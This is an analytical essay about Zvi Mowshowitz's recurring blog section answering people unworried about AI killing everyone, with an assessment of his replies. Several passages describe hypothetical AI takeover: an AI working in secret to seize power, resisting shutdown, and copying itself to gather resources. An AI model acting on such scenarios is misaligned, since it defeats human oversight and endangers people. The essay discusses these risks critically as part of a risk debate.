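# Zvi Mowshowitz's recurring section "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone"

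## What the section is and how it began in spring 2023

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers many subjects but is now mainly about AI. Since February 2023 he has published a long post there about once a week, numbered "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on, that rounds up AI news in a few dozen short titled sections. In one section, usually near the end, he collects the views of people who are not worried, or not very worried, that AI will kill everyone, and mostly answers them. The longest version of its heading is "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

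The weekly roundup is one of about five posts Mowshowitz writes each week. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast that has had him on eleven times, calls him "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle" in *Pick Your Poison*. He considers himself a journalist who works fast, and he warns readers that he cannot fully check every fact.

The section is about extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all humans. Most of the argument concerns AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) and superintelligence (an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task), neither of which existed when the section began. Because companies use "AI safety" for many other things, Mowshowitz often uses the half-joking name "notkilleveryoneism" for the narrower concern. In April 2023, for example, OpenAI published its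 approach to safety, with headings on protecting children, respecting privacy and improving factual accuracy. Mowshowitz found the document perfectly reasonable as AI safety, but complained that nobody reading it would learn that the technology might one day threaten humanity's existence. People who think extinction is likely are called "doomers", a name their critics use more than they do.

### Mowshowitz's own position

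Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known pessimist in the field, holds that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Mowshowitz holds that if anyone builds it "under anything like current conditions, everyone probably dies". He leaves open that a better prepared world might survive. The word "probably" reflects an old disagreement, as he wrote in April 2023 that the best criticism of Yudkowsky had always been how certain Yudkowsky was. Their views are still close by most people's standards. In the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that he would be celebrating if he thought the chance of doom were only 15 per cent.

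In 2023, Mowshowitz argued that if people create something better than humans at steering events, it will end up deciding how matter gets arranged, and most arrangements of matter contain no living people. This argument did not depend on any particular story of how the disaster happens. In May 2023 he listed nine possible attitudes to the various scenarios and put himself at a variant of the sixth. He thought no single route to doom was overwhelmingly likely, but he saw many plausible paths to defeat and no good ones to victory. He placed Paul Christiano, a researcher on alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend), at the fifth position and Yudkowsky at the ninth.

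Mowshowitz also counts some outcomes short of extinction as doom. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live well in an economy of AIs as long as property rights held, since even a tiny share of a fast-growing economy may be a growing amount. Mowshowitz answered that humans would keep losing wealth through spending, manipulation and the need to hire AIs for protection, and that high returns on capital would not last. "I still count such scenarios as doomed," he wrote. He expects a similar loss of control even if someone solves alignment cheaply, because competing people would set AIs loose to pursue their various agendas. A person may therefore agree with much of his forecast and still be among the unworried because they mind the outcome less.

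Short of that, he is close to an optimist. In spring 2023 he expected AI to leave plenty of jobs for people, thought the extinction risk from GPT-4 (OpenAI's new model that March) had been close to zero, and wanted governments to let people build far more houses and power plants. After GPT-5 came out in 2025, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* that he now expected the big advances modestly later than before. He rated the risk higher, though, because of policy mistakes on chip exports to China and new alignment trouble from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results.

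In April 2023 Mowshowitz complained that the worried side had never produced a canonical explanation of its case that could adjust to each reader's objections, and he called the usual reasons for not having one excuses. *The Crux List* (2023) gives his own account of the cruxes, the questions whose answers determine a person's conclusion. There are many of them, which is a problem for a format built on short replies, because two people who both dismiss extinction risk may reject the argument at quite different points.

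### From "bad takes" to "other people"

In the section's earliest forerunners, Mowshowitz sorted opinions by quality. *AI #4*, his roundup for the week of GPT-4's release in March 2023, had one section for "Relatively Reasonable" takes on notkilleveryoneism and another for "Bad" ones. Each section has a short comment in the contents list at the top, and the one for the bad takes was "They are not taking this seriously." The comment for the next section, the closing jokes, was "So why should you?" He kept both sections of takes in *AI #5* a little over a week later, where he called the reasonable takes "a happily expanding section" and his comment in the contents list for the bad ones was "They never stop."

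The sixth roundup, in early April, included "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes" again. Its first target was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had described people terrified of AI as unhinged. Mowshowitz pointed out that by this reasoning, terrified people are too hysterical to be believed, but if nobody were terrified, that would show there was nothing to fear. Otherwise he mocked LeCun rather than argue with him, because LeCun admitted to offering no arguments either. Despite its title, the section also included a remark Mowshowitz agreed with. Paul Graham, the investor who co-founded Y Combinator, had observed that people who understand AI well worry about it more than people who don't, the reverse of the pattern with vaccines or nuclear power.

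In the rest of that section, Mowshowitz discussed arguments he said he kept encountering, mostly without naming anyone who made them. One was that an AI could not seize power suddenly, because it would have to work in secret and succeed on the first try, and nobody gets a new science right on the first try. Mowshowitz replied that something vastly smarter than us, with enough computing power to simulate the physics, might well get it right. He added that a failed attempt would matter only if it exposed the AI, that even an exposed AI would not be easy to shut down, and that a clever AI would take a different path if this one was too risky.

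Another argument was that humanity would notice strange events and unite to stop them. He replied that even with very strong evidence of a superintelligence loose on the internet, people would squabble until it was too late and not even manage to switch the internet off. His answers to the first argument address its premises and are fairly good. This reply is a forecast about politics, which he called "vastly overdetermined" and supported mainly by citing the film *Don't Look Up*. Governments had closed much of the world economy within a few weeks in 2020, so someone who remembered that could reasonably have forecast something else.

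A separate section in the same roundup, "Enemies of the People", covered people who would not mind if AI killed everyone. It began with those who want humanity to shrink or die out to protect the environment or prevent suffering, then turned to those content to hand the world to AI, a view now often called successionism. Hanson had written that "emphasizing AI risk is quite literally 'othering' the AIs". Mowshowitz said that few things made his blood boil like this, and replied that an AI is other than a human, as are cats, cardboard boxes and volcanoes. His reply assumes an answer to Hanson's question, which was whether an artificial mind belongs in the same category as those things. Mowshowitz gave his actual reason nearby, writing that he wants humans to keep control of the future "whether or not that which replaces us is self-aware". He also admitted that it is hard to know how often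 an apparent dispute over risk is really about whether human survival matters.

The later heading first appears in this same post, as an aside. At the end of a passage on worried people, Mowshowitz wrote that he was not giving the others a named section that week, but that "it is only fair to note that Some Other People Are Not Worried". The eighth roundup, published two weeks later in the second half of April, has a section called "Other People Are Not Worried AI Might Kill Everyone", so the heading dates from that post or the one before it. In the contents list, he wrote that he had "thankfully moved away from quoting a bunch of bad takes each week", and proposed a bingo card for them instead.

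Under the new name, the section grouped people by what they thought instead of labelling their arguments "bad takes" before the reader had seen them, so someone with a good argument could in theory appear there. LeCun returned in the April instalment with a stronger case than before. He pointed out that leaders routinely direct staff who are cleverer than they are, and asked why anyone should fear directing clever machines. Humans struggle for dominance because evolution gave them the drive, he argued, whereas AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit". Alignment researchers dispute whether anyone knows how to hardwire such a drive. The instalment also featured the writers Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who held that "safetyism", an exaggerated fear of risk, had itself become one of the biggest existential risks. Mowshowitz accepted their many examples of excessive caution,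 but objected that they never considered what it would mean to build minds, or whether the warnings had merit.

By early May the title was "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and the entries could be very short. In one, Mowshowitz responded to the essayist Freddie deBoer, who had argued that nobody should expect to live at the one moment when everything changes, given how many years of human history there have been. Mowshowitz called this a far worse version of a familiar argument, because it weights all years equally, and ended with "Sigh." He did not explain what was wrong with equal weighting. Presumably the problem is that far more people are alive in a modern year than in an ancient one, so a randomly chosen person is much more likely to live in a crowded century than a randomly chosen year is to fall in one.

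By the instalment a week later, the heading covered people with no fear of AI, people resigned to the danger and people who feared something else. Megan McArdle, a *Washington Post* columnist, thought the situation would justify a ban on advanced AI if a ban were possible, but because she considered a race inevitable, she preferred hope to dread. Mowshowitz included the economist Tyler Cowen because Geoffrey Hinton's alarm had not changed his views. Hinton, a deep-learning pioneer, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Sneha Revanur, the teenage founder of the campaign group Encode Justice, was worried about AI, but Mowshowitz illustrated her kind of worry with a line about a campaign for a Californian law on children's online privacy. He was confident that she belonged in the section.

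Perhaps "Not As Worried" suits such a mixture better. The section's title had "Not Worried" in *AI #14* and *AI #15*, in June 2023, and "Not As Worried" in *AI #27*, at the end of that August. Mowshowitz used "Not Worried" again in *AI #156* in February 2026, and "Not as Worried" in *AI #196* in November. Because the wording goes back and forth, it is weak evidence of any change in whom he means to include.

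### How an instalment works

The early roundups followed the same order as the later ones. In *AI #5*, sections 2 to 23 were mostly about what AI systems could do and who was selling them, sections 24 to 30 were mostly about safety and extinction, and section 31 was for jokes. The section on people who are not worried therefore comes after a long stretch of news and usually after several sections on danger.

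In the settled format, the section directly follows its counterpart, "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone". In early May 2023, several sections on regulation and other matters still separated the two. Mowshowitz often gives a verdict on the entries in the section's line in the table of contents, far above the section itself. In the section, he quotes a post or passage under its author's name, or paraphrases it with a link, and then replies. His replies range from one word to several paragraphs.

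Readers can judge an unworried person's case more directly when Mowshowitz quotes it than when he paraphrases it. In April 2023, LeCun's case appeared in his own words, while McArdle's appeared in a summary under the label "Team Unjustified Hope", with an invitation to read the column for anyone who thought the summary unfair. The quotations are not always verbatim, because Mowshowitz's rules let him shorten passages, fix typos and change paragraph breaks, usually without marking the changes. He promises to keep all relevant context, correct mistakes that people report, and try to leave out anyone who asks to be excluded.

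Other parts of the roundup also cover arguments. "Rhetorical Innovation" collects good and bad ways of making the case, from any side, so items belong there for the argument rather than the attitude of the person making it. "People Just Say Things", as its title suggests, collects loose assertions. These divisions are not strict, and in spring 2023 some of the more substantial scepticism appeared outside the "Not As Worried" section. For example, Mowshowitz filed an exchange between Hinton and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos under Hinton. Domingos had written that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton replied that most people once thought the earth was flat, and asked Domingos for a plan to stop a much smarter machine from manipulating people into giving it control.

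Mowshowitz also gave a separate section to a finding that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, were not very concerned about AI. He relayed the accounts of two people with inside knowledge of the exercise. He wrote that he felt comfortable dismissing the result if the forecasters' main reason was doubt that AI would transform the world this century, though he would wait for the full report. The finding was a more serious challenge to his position than anything under the "Not Worried" heading in the same roundup.

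## Summer 2023: the early entries and whether the replies work

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the deep-learning pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 250 university professors. Mowshowitz signed it too. The section in his fourteenth roundup, published that week, is a good test of his replies because several of the people in it explained their reasons at length elsewhere.

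Press coverage that week could make unworried experts look rarer than they were. Fortune (2023) presented LeCun, Hinton and Bengio as three "godfathers" warning the industry to slow down, though LeCun had spent the spring ridiculing such warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority* (2023), a careful dissent, argued that a global priority should be both urgent and important, as the war in Ukraine and the continuing pandemic plainly were. It added that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they ought to shut down their data centres. Mowshowitz did not include this essay in the instalment. He collected hostile reactions in a separate section on the statement, and many of them accused the signatories of marketing or of wanting rules that would keep out competitors.

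### Replacement by AI

Hanson had the most developed argument in the instalment. Mowshowitz introduced it as the case that we should create AGI "and allow it to wipe out humanity". In his summary, humans will change beyond recognition anyway, and preventing that would require universal mind control and giving up on space, so it makes no sense to favour humans over AIs.

Hanson published the fullest version two months later in Quillette, as *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that for at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. People are now giving AIs a tendency to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and those AIs will pass it on to the AIs they help build. He concludes that AIs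 are literally our descendants, and that natural selection does not favour creatures that fight their descendants for being strange. Hanson compares people who worry about AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber those at home.

Mowshowitz called the argument "remarkably anti-persuasive" and predicted that the more people understood it, the more they would favour the policies Hanson opposes. He may be right, but a prediction about how readers will react does not rebut any step of the argument. He could have objected that people have no reason to want something just because natural selection favours it. He could also have pointed out that children usually outlive their parents without killing them, whereas people who worry about extinction fear for those alive now.

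*Does AI risk "other" the AIs* reconstructs Hanson's complaint. On this account, worried people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder and steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson holds that neither expectation is true, so the extra fear is mere partiality. The essay locates the dispute in whether those expectations are true. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, paraphrases a debate in which Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, suggested that human biology limits how far human values can drift, while an AI could value anything. Hanson replied that humans are highly plastic. The instalment does not mention this factual disagreement.

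The summary also leaves out Hanson's reasons for thinking a massacre unlikely. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*, had already argued in April that technical advances are rarely very uneven, that technologies rarely improve abilities across the board, and that powerful technologies rarely stay secret for long inside one project. In the Quillette essay he added that a murderous AI would have to overpower all the other AIs as well as humanity. Hanson accepts that AIs will eventually replace humans but does not expect one to kill everybody soon.

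A week later, Mowshowitz put the disagreement better, in a short reply to Hanson that showed their difference in values. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) had made an evolutionary case for worry, and a magazine version of it argued that competition among AIs would select for selfishness and self-preservation. Hanson answered that evolution had designed everything on Earth, and asked why we should fear it in this case. Mowshowitz replied that the problem was "a distinct lack of humans", which Hanson was fine with and he was not.

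Mowshowitz offered no argument against Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped invent an important kind of neural network. According to Mowshowitz, Schmidhuber had told *Forbes* that AIs would soon be smarter than people, set their own goals and take over the resources of the cosmos. In Mowshowitz's account, Schmidhuber also said that people warning about AI mostly wanted publicity, and that there was no "we" who could act together to stop it. Mowshowitz called the interview "a Lovecraftian horror" and joked about its title.

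Schmidhuber does have a reason for calm, which is that he expects AIs to be interested in people. It appears in the title of The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), and it fits his research. He told the consulting firm BCG that he was proud of having worked out how to build curiosity into machines that learn from their own experiments. One section earlier in the same roundup, Mowshowitz had reproduced a decent answer to this argument, though he did not connect the two. It was Yudkowsky's reply to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who hoped that an AI with complicated goals might spare some resources for people. Yudkowsky asked which goal would be best served by keeping humans around, and in what condition the AI would keep them. A curious AI might study humans as specimens, or lose interest once it had learned enough.

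### Asteroids, pandemics and climate change

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and teaches machine learning to very large online audiences, listed three dangers to "large parts of humanity": the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid. He wrote that AI would be a key part of the solution, so anyone who wants humanity to thrive for the next thousand years should want AI to go faster. Mowshowitz said he was a big fan of people bringing up asteroids, because it "proves that the person is not doing math".

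The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that allow the calculation. He estimated the risks of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, over the next hundred years. Speeding up AI helps only with an asteroid that would have arrived before AI developed at the slower pace, so the last column gives a ten-year share of each risk, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the century.

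| Danger | Ord's estimate for a century | Share in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 1 in 300 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | depends on when people build it |

Delaying AI by ten years would thus add about one chance in ten million of dying from an asteroid that AI would have stopped. On Ord's figure for the risk from AI, the delay makes up for this if it reduces that risk by one part in a million. If the risk from AI is only 1 in 10,000, the delay would have to reduce it by one part in a thousand. Mowshowitz is right that asteroids are a reason to hurry only if the risk from AI is practically nil.

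Ng's list also had two other items. If "the next pandemic" includes engineered ones, the ten-year total for his whole list is about 1 in 290. A ten-year delay would then be worth it only if it cut Ord's AI risk from 10 per cent to about 9.66 per cent. That seems achievable, but if the risk from AI is really 1 in 1,000, no delay could be worth it, because the whole AI risk is smaller than the risk from waiting. This calculation favours Ng, since it assumes that AI would abolish all these dangers and would never help anyone design a pathogen. With natural pandemics only, the ten-year total falls to about 1 in 9,000. But Ng was talking about large parts of humanity, and many disasters could kill a billion people without causing extinction.

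The result therefore depends on the estimate for AI, which Ng rejects. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a US Senate forum that the technology had "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" and compared it to electricity. Astronomers can estimate asteroid impacts from craters and sky surveys, but Ord's figure for AI is his own judgement, so nobody can correct Ng's arithmetic by citing it. Mowshowitz quoted a better response than his own from Yudkowsky, who asked whether Ng agreed that the argument should not convince anyone who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz allowed that a person who names pandemics or climate change may just be doing the maths wrong, but he treated the asteroid, the weakest of the three examples, as proof of carelessness.

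### Forecasts of slow progress

Brian Chau, a writer with a technical background, expected trouble if AGI came but did not expect it soon. In *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, he argued that hardware had improved through gains that engineers can make only once. Machine learning consists largely of repetitive arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so moving it from ordinary processors to graphics chips, which do many sums at the same time, sped it up several times over. Writing instructions specifically for machine learning removed another large inefficiency. Chau compared the old arrangement to a nuclear plant that powers a giant torch, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the torch is a huge improvement that engineers can make only once.

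He thought money would become the limit after that. He cited an estimate that training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would cost about $300 million, and that training one ten times larger would cost about $30 billion. He concluded that progress was slowing or about to slow, that economists should assume AI abilities near those of 2023, and that the chance of AGI by 2043 was under 5 per cent.

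Mowshowitz's reply to Chau is the best in the instalment. He pointed to the enormous growth in money and attention going into AI, and said that he kept finding obvious ideas nobody had tried. He added that hardware has repeatedly seemed to run out of improvements and then improved anyway. He granted that some methods might be near hard limits and thanked Chau for the perspective on hardware. His claim about untried ideas was only an impression, but he addressed the inference that matters, that limits on some methods imply an overall slowdown.

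AI's diminishing returns were never in doubt. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to 75 per cent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting in 2024 under Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that returns in AI had diminished from the start and that developers had planned their models around the measured curves. A method can yield less per dollar every year and still change the world if spending multiplies and people find new methods.

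By December 2026 Chau's forecast of a general slowdown had failed. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many academic subjects, was 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2 per cent with tools. The prediction for 2043 is still open but looks much too low. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI might outdo top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, which leaves far more than a 5 per cent chance by 2043.

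Mowshowitz gave one sentence to Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of neural networks, who claimed that his track record was quite good and that AGI was not coming soon. Mowshowitz did not reply to either claim, and nobody can check the first without the forecasts behind it. The second has held up if AGI means doing nearly all valuable work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed only 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But the share had doubled from 23 per cent in March, and the claim gives no date for "soon". Marcus deserves some credit for the literal claim, but none for any suggestion that progress would be slow.

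### Concessions and short answers

Jeni Tennison, a British specialist in data policy, was frustrated by a new paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. As Mowshowitz paraphrased her, people, companies and governments can also resist being shut down, find security holes and manipulate others, so there was nothing special to fear from an AI doing so. He replied that the considerations did not "run in the direction Jeni thinks they do", but gave no reason. One reason is that a company depends on staff who can refuse orders or talk to the police, while an AI that could copy itself would not need such staff. Tennison's comparison still has some force, since societies have long experience of restraining powerful organisations, but Mowshowitz's paraphrase is too sarcastic to show how she would have used the comparison. Mowshowitz also admitted that he was behind and had not yet evaluated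 the paper.

Mowshowitz was more generous toward the argument from ageing populations, which Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Arvind Krishna of IBM had raised. He agreed that countries with fewer workers have more to gain from automation and less to fear from unemployment. He even said this could justify developing dangerous AI if the alternative were catastrophic. His only objection was that a low birth rate would not stop an AGI from killing people. That is correct, but the argument is about labour shortages and does not depend on a low birth rate making AGI safe.

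In two other entries, Mowshowitz qualified claims from his own side. Yudkowsky had said that nobody claims current models threaten humanity's existence, and that pretending otherwise was lying. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but would not entirely rule out danger from future models the size of GPT-4 after years of software improvements. In the other entry, a poster called Bepis feared that people would torture AIs for entertainment and wondered whether humanity should continue. Mowshowitz browsed the relevant forum, found that most of it was about other things, and noted that its users were not typical of humanity.

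### What to call them

The next section of the same roundup discussed what to call people who think nothing can go wrong with AI. Yudkowsky wanted a word as short as "doomer" and no ruder. He thought "AI lemmings" was less polite and "AI utopians" was inaccurate. Mowshowitz's best suggestion was "Faithers", which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had also proposed. But "Faither" is ruder than "doomer", because it implies that the person has no evidence, while "doomer" describes what the person expects to happen.

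Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, had a different concern, that one name would cover three positions. Some people think AGI will not be very capable, fast or disruptive. Others think any sufficiently smart mind will be kind, or that if it kills everyone, this is for the best. A third group considers prediction unscientific and wants to build first and deal with dangers once they appear. Bensinger called this last view "blind empiricism" and admitted that its holders would not put it so bluntly. Yudkowsky added that they apply the rule selectively, letting LeCun predict that AIs will be submissive but demanding direct observation from anyone who predicts the opposite.

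Bensinger's scheme fits much of the instalment. Chau and Marcus belong broadly in the first group, and Hanson and Schmidhuber somewhere in the second. The scheme has no obvious place for a person who accepts a small risk of extinction for large benefits, a position Mowshowitz recognised as coherent the following week. It is also a classification by opponents, and its third category describes a failing more than a belief. "Faithers" never became the section's title. In the comments, some readers proposed "deniers", by analogy with climate change, and another objected that the evidence about AI was nowhere near as settled.

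### The principle of charity

*AI #15*, a week later, was subtitled "The Principle of Charity". Two people Mowshowitz greatly respected had written posts with "remarkably terrible" arguments. Judging by the rest of the roundup, they were Cowen, who had called the extinction statement a mistake, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Mowshowitz wrote detailed replies, deleted them after deciding that they missed the point, and promised to explain the following week what had led such people to write such things. His use of the phrase differed from its usual meaning in philosophy, which is interpreting an opponent's words in their most reasonable form before criticising them.

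Mowshowitz's sympathy for their motives was kind, but explaining why someone holds a view doesn't show that the view is wrong. In the same instalment he criticised Andreessen for doing this, passing on a remark that Andreessen's case was "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for explaining away an argument through the motives of the person making it. Andreessen did plenty of that in his essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, but he also argued that AI is code without the drives that evolution gave living things, so expecting it to want to kill people is a category error. Mowshowitz called the essay's arguments puzzlingly poor and quoted none of them.

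Elsewhere in the roundup he endorsed a stricter standard. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had written that most people worried about extinction and most people worried about bias are sincere, and that fruitful discussion requires being open to that possibility. Mowshowitz said the bar for publicly accusing someone of bad faith should be very high, and that he considered it met exactly once in all his roundups.

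Andrew Ng benefited most. He had said that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction and asked whom he should talk to. In *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, he described "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind". Only a week after the asteroid joke, Mowshowitz offered to talk to him in almost any form and praised him for consulting Bengio and working through concrete threats. The historian and novelist Ada Palmer got a milder entry, though Mowshowitz included her on weak evidence. She was worried about pay for creative workers, and he counted her as unworried about extinction because she seemed to assume that it would not come up.

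The journalist Mike Solana got a worse reply. He had written that, apart from a few Bay Area rationalists, the people warning of extinction did not believe their own warnings. He also asked how AI would destroy the world, what governments should do and why the signatories were still building it. Mowshowitz replied that the signatories were trying to convey one important sentence and Solana was calling them liars. That was fair, but some of the questions were good, and Mowshowitz took the last one seriously elsewhere in the same roundup. He listed possible reasons for staying in the field, including money, career, the belief that AGI is inevitable and the view that it is worth human extinction. But he did not refer Solana to that list when he announced that he was done with him on AI, except when Solana was funny.

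The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa argued that effective altruists, members of a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good, promoted extinction risk to repair their reputation after the fall of their donor Sam Bankman-Fried. Mowshowitz introduced the entry with "People. Will. Just. Keep. Making. Stuff. Up." He answered that extinction risk had been their leading cause for years, and quoted the forecaster Nate Silver's remark that this would be "a hell of long con". The dates refute Giansiracusa's explanation, but they do not bear on whether the danger is real, which he had said was too early to judge. The technology executive Emmett Shear attacked that position as a willingness to roll the dice, and Mowshowitz agreed. The quotation from Giansiracusa breaks off at "What I do strongly believe is that", so readers never learn what he wanted done.

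Mowshowitz wrote that week's roundup while wildfire smoke covered New York, and told readers he could not think fully straight and was going with what he had.

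## Autumn 2023 to 2025: who recurs, which arguments recur, and who is left out

The section shrank after the early summer of 2023. It named nine people in *AI #14* and four in *AI #27*, at the end of August. By late 2025 Mowshowitz was leaving it out for weeks at a time. The table lists the people he named in five instalments, along with four roundups without the section.

| Roundup | Person | Argument | Reply |
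|---|---|---|---|
| *AI #27*, late August 2023 | Gary Marcus | Very low estimates of doom make no sense, but authoritarianism and corporate greed are dangers too | Mostly agreement, then a short argued answer |
| | Yann LeCun | None stated | None |
| | Bindu Reddy | AI is a tool with an off-switch unless it becomes conscious, and alarmists want attention | Long argued answer |
| | Samuel Hammond | Nobody can control AI's spread, so society must adapt | Friendly argued answer |
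| *AI #37*, November 2023 | "Sergey" | Fear of AI is largely fear of capitalism | Long argued answer |
| | Peter Thiel | Totalitarianism is the greater danger | One sentence |
| Mid-June 2024 | Demis Hassabis | Accelerationists do not understand the technology | Agreement |
| Early September 2024 | "Gappy" | Concern has faded and current models seem harmless | Answers point by point, one of them a joke |
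| | Steve Hou | Safety staff left OpenAI over resources | One sarcastic sentence |
| Four roundups, mid-November to about the start of December 2025 | No section | | |
| Mid-December 2025 | Nobody named | AGI is too far off to worry about | Short argued answer |

These nine roundups are a small, uneven sample of the roughly 120 that Mowshowitz published in the period. None comes from the fourteen months before November 2025, although the section appeared in January 2025, in *AI #101*, and again that September. The sample can show what sorts of entry he wrote, but not how often he wrote each.

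### Who appears

Nobody appears twice in the five instalments. LeCun, the section's first target in spring 2023, has one line, "Yann LeCun argument watch." Marcus was in the section in early summer and again in August. Marc Andreessen, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson do not appear.

They appear elsewhere in the same roundups. Mowshowitz mentioned LeCun in June 2024 for reposting a claim that a California AI safety bill was a plot to kill the industry, and Andreessen in November 2025 for picking a quarrel with the Pope. He said in June 2024 that Hanson was right to worry about falling birth rates and cultural drift. Cowen comes up more often than any of them, and Mowshowitz usually gives him a proper reply.

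Several people in the table are worried to some degree. Marcus had argued that even a modest chance of doom justifies expensive precautions, and had quoted Katja Grace's point that what matters is how far people can reduce the danger. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Mowshowitz included him for his explanation of why other people are calm. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, was among the unworried in June 2023, but by August he was in the section on worried people, where Mowshowitz called him "one of the first of the better critics we need". Roon complained that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, do not believe in AGI and so have no plans for it.

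### Six kinds of argument

Most reasons for calm in the roundups fall into six kinds, though one person may combine several. The most common in this sample is that AI will stay weak or arrive slowly. In September 2024 a poster called Gappy asked whether people had got used to the best current models and found them unthreatening. Mowshowitz agreed that people had learned that models of GPT-4's level were mostly harmless, and said that many were making a mistake by assuming the same of future ones. Gappy also asked whether the largest companies would invest in a threat to humanity's existence, and Mowshowitz answered, "Sorry, just yes."

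In June 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that when he meets someone who is unworried about AI, he assumes by default that the true reason is disbelief in AGI. He repeated this in December 2025, adding that some unworried people do expect AI to be nice, but that more and more now say AGI is too far away to matter. By then "far" meant ten or twenty years, which he did not think was long.

A survey Mowshowitz discussed in the September 2024 roundup counts against the theory. About half of the Chinese students in it expected AI to become more intelligent than humans, but only 18 per cent were even somewhat concerned that it might threaten humanity. He was baffled and wanted to see how the same students had answered both questions. Even if every concerned student also expected smarter AI, about 32 per cent of all the students expected it and were not concerned. They may have been thinking of a distant future,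 in which case part of his theory could still hold.

Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI, argued in August 2023 that AI would be easy to control. Reddy accepted that AI could outperform people at many tasks, but said it would remain a tool with an off-switch unless it became conscious and acquired a will of its own, which Reddy considered close to impossible by accident. Mowshowitz replied that AI could be dangerous without being conscious. Anyone can wrap a model in software that repeatedly prompts it for what a motivated agent would do next and then carries out the answer. If the model were powerful enough and the goal open-ended, it could kill everyone. He added that AIs that copy themselves whenever they gain resources would end up with nearly all the resources, whether or not they were conscious.

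This answers the claim about consciousness well. But he did not address the off-switch, which most readers would ask about, and he wrote twice that he was confused about how anyone could disagree. He should have answered that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and that a company whose business depends on an AI has a reason to leave it on.

None of the five instalments includes the view that predicting extinction is unscientific. Mowshowitz answered it in the neighbouring section of *AI #27*, after someone had apparently called the prediction unfalsifiable. He said it was highly falsifiable, but that a test that went the wrong way would be very unsafe. That is true of extinction itself, but critics can still fairly ask which results short of extinction would change worried people's minds.

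Thiel, for example, put another danger first in November 2023, when he claimed that the greatest danger from AI is human totalitarianism. Mowshowitz replied only that Thiel was not asking what keeps the present balance of power in place. That reply is too short, because totalitarianism is a serious objection to many proposals for controlling AI. Monitoring every powerful computer in the world would require an authority with global reach. Mowshowitz had addressed a related problem in August, arguing that letting everyone have powerful AI would require more surveillance than restricting the models would.

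Mowshowitz treated accusations about motives unevenly. He ignored Reddy's claim that alarmists were "preying on our fears" for engagement and advertising revenue. In *AI #37* he gave more attention to a gentler version, relayed by a poster called Sergey, that anxiety about AI is really anxiety about capitalism. Mowshowitz agreed that this explained a substantial part of the worry, and said that enthusiasm for capitalism explained even more of the lack of worry. He also thought the comparison was a good one. New technology has repeatedly destroyed jobs and created others, and people ended up richer, but nothing more capable than a human was competing for the new jobs. If AIs can do the new jobs too, and can copy themselves, he argued, people will lose out.

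It is one of his best replies in the sample because he treated an insult as an argument and found some merit in it. The reply leaves out comparative advantage, the principle that a worse producer can still gain from trade by specialising in what it does least badly. The usual answer is that gains from trade do not guarantee a wage a person can live on, especially if AIs compete with people for land and energy.

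In 2023 Mowshowitz said that the bar for publicly alleging bad faith should be very high, but by November 2025 he was alleging it himself. He wrote of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, "Presumably he's simply lying as per usual." The remark appeared outside the section and was about a claim that effective altruists were behind some piece of news.

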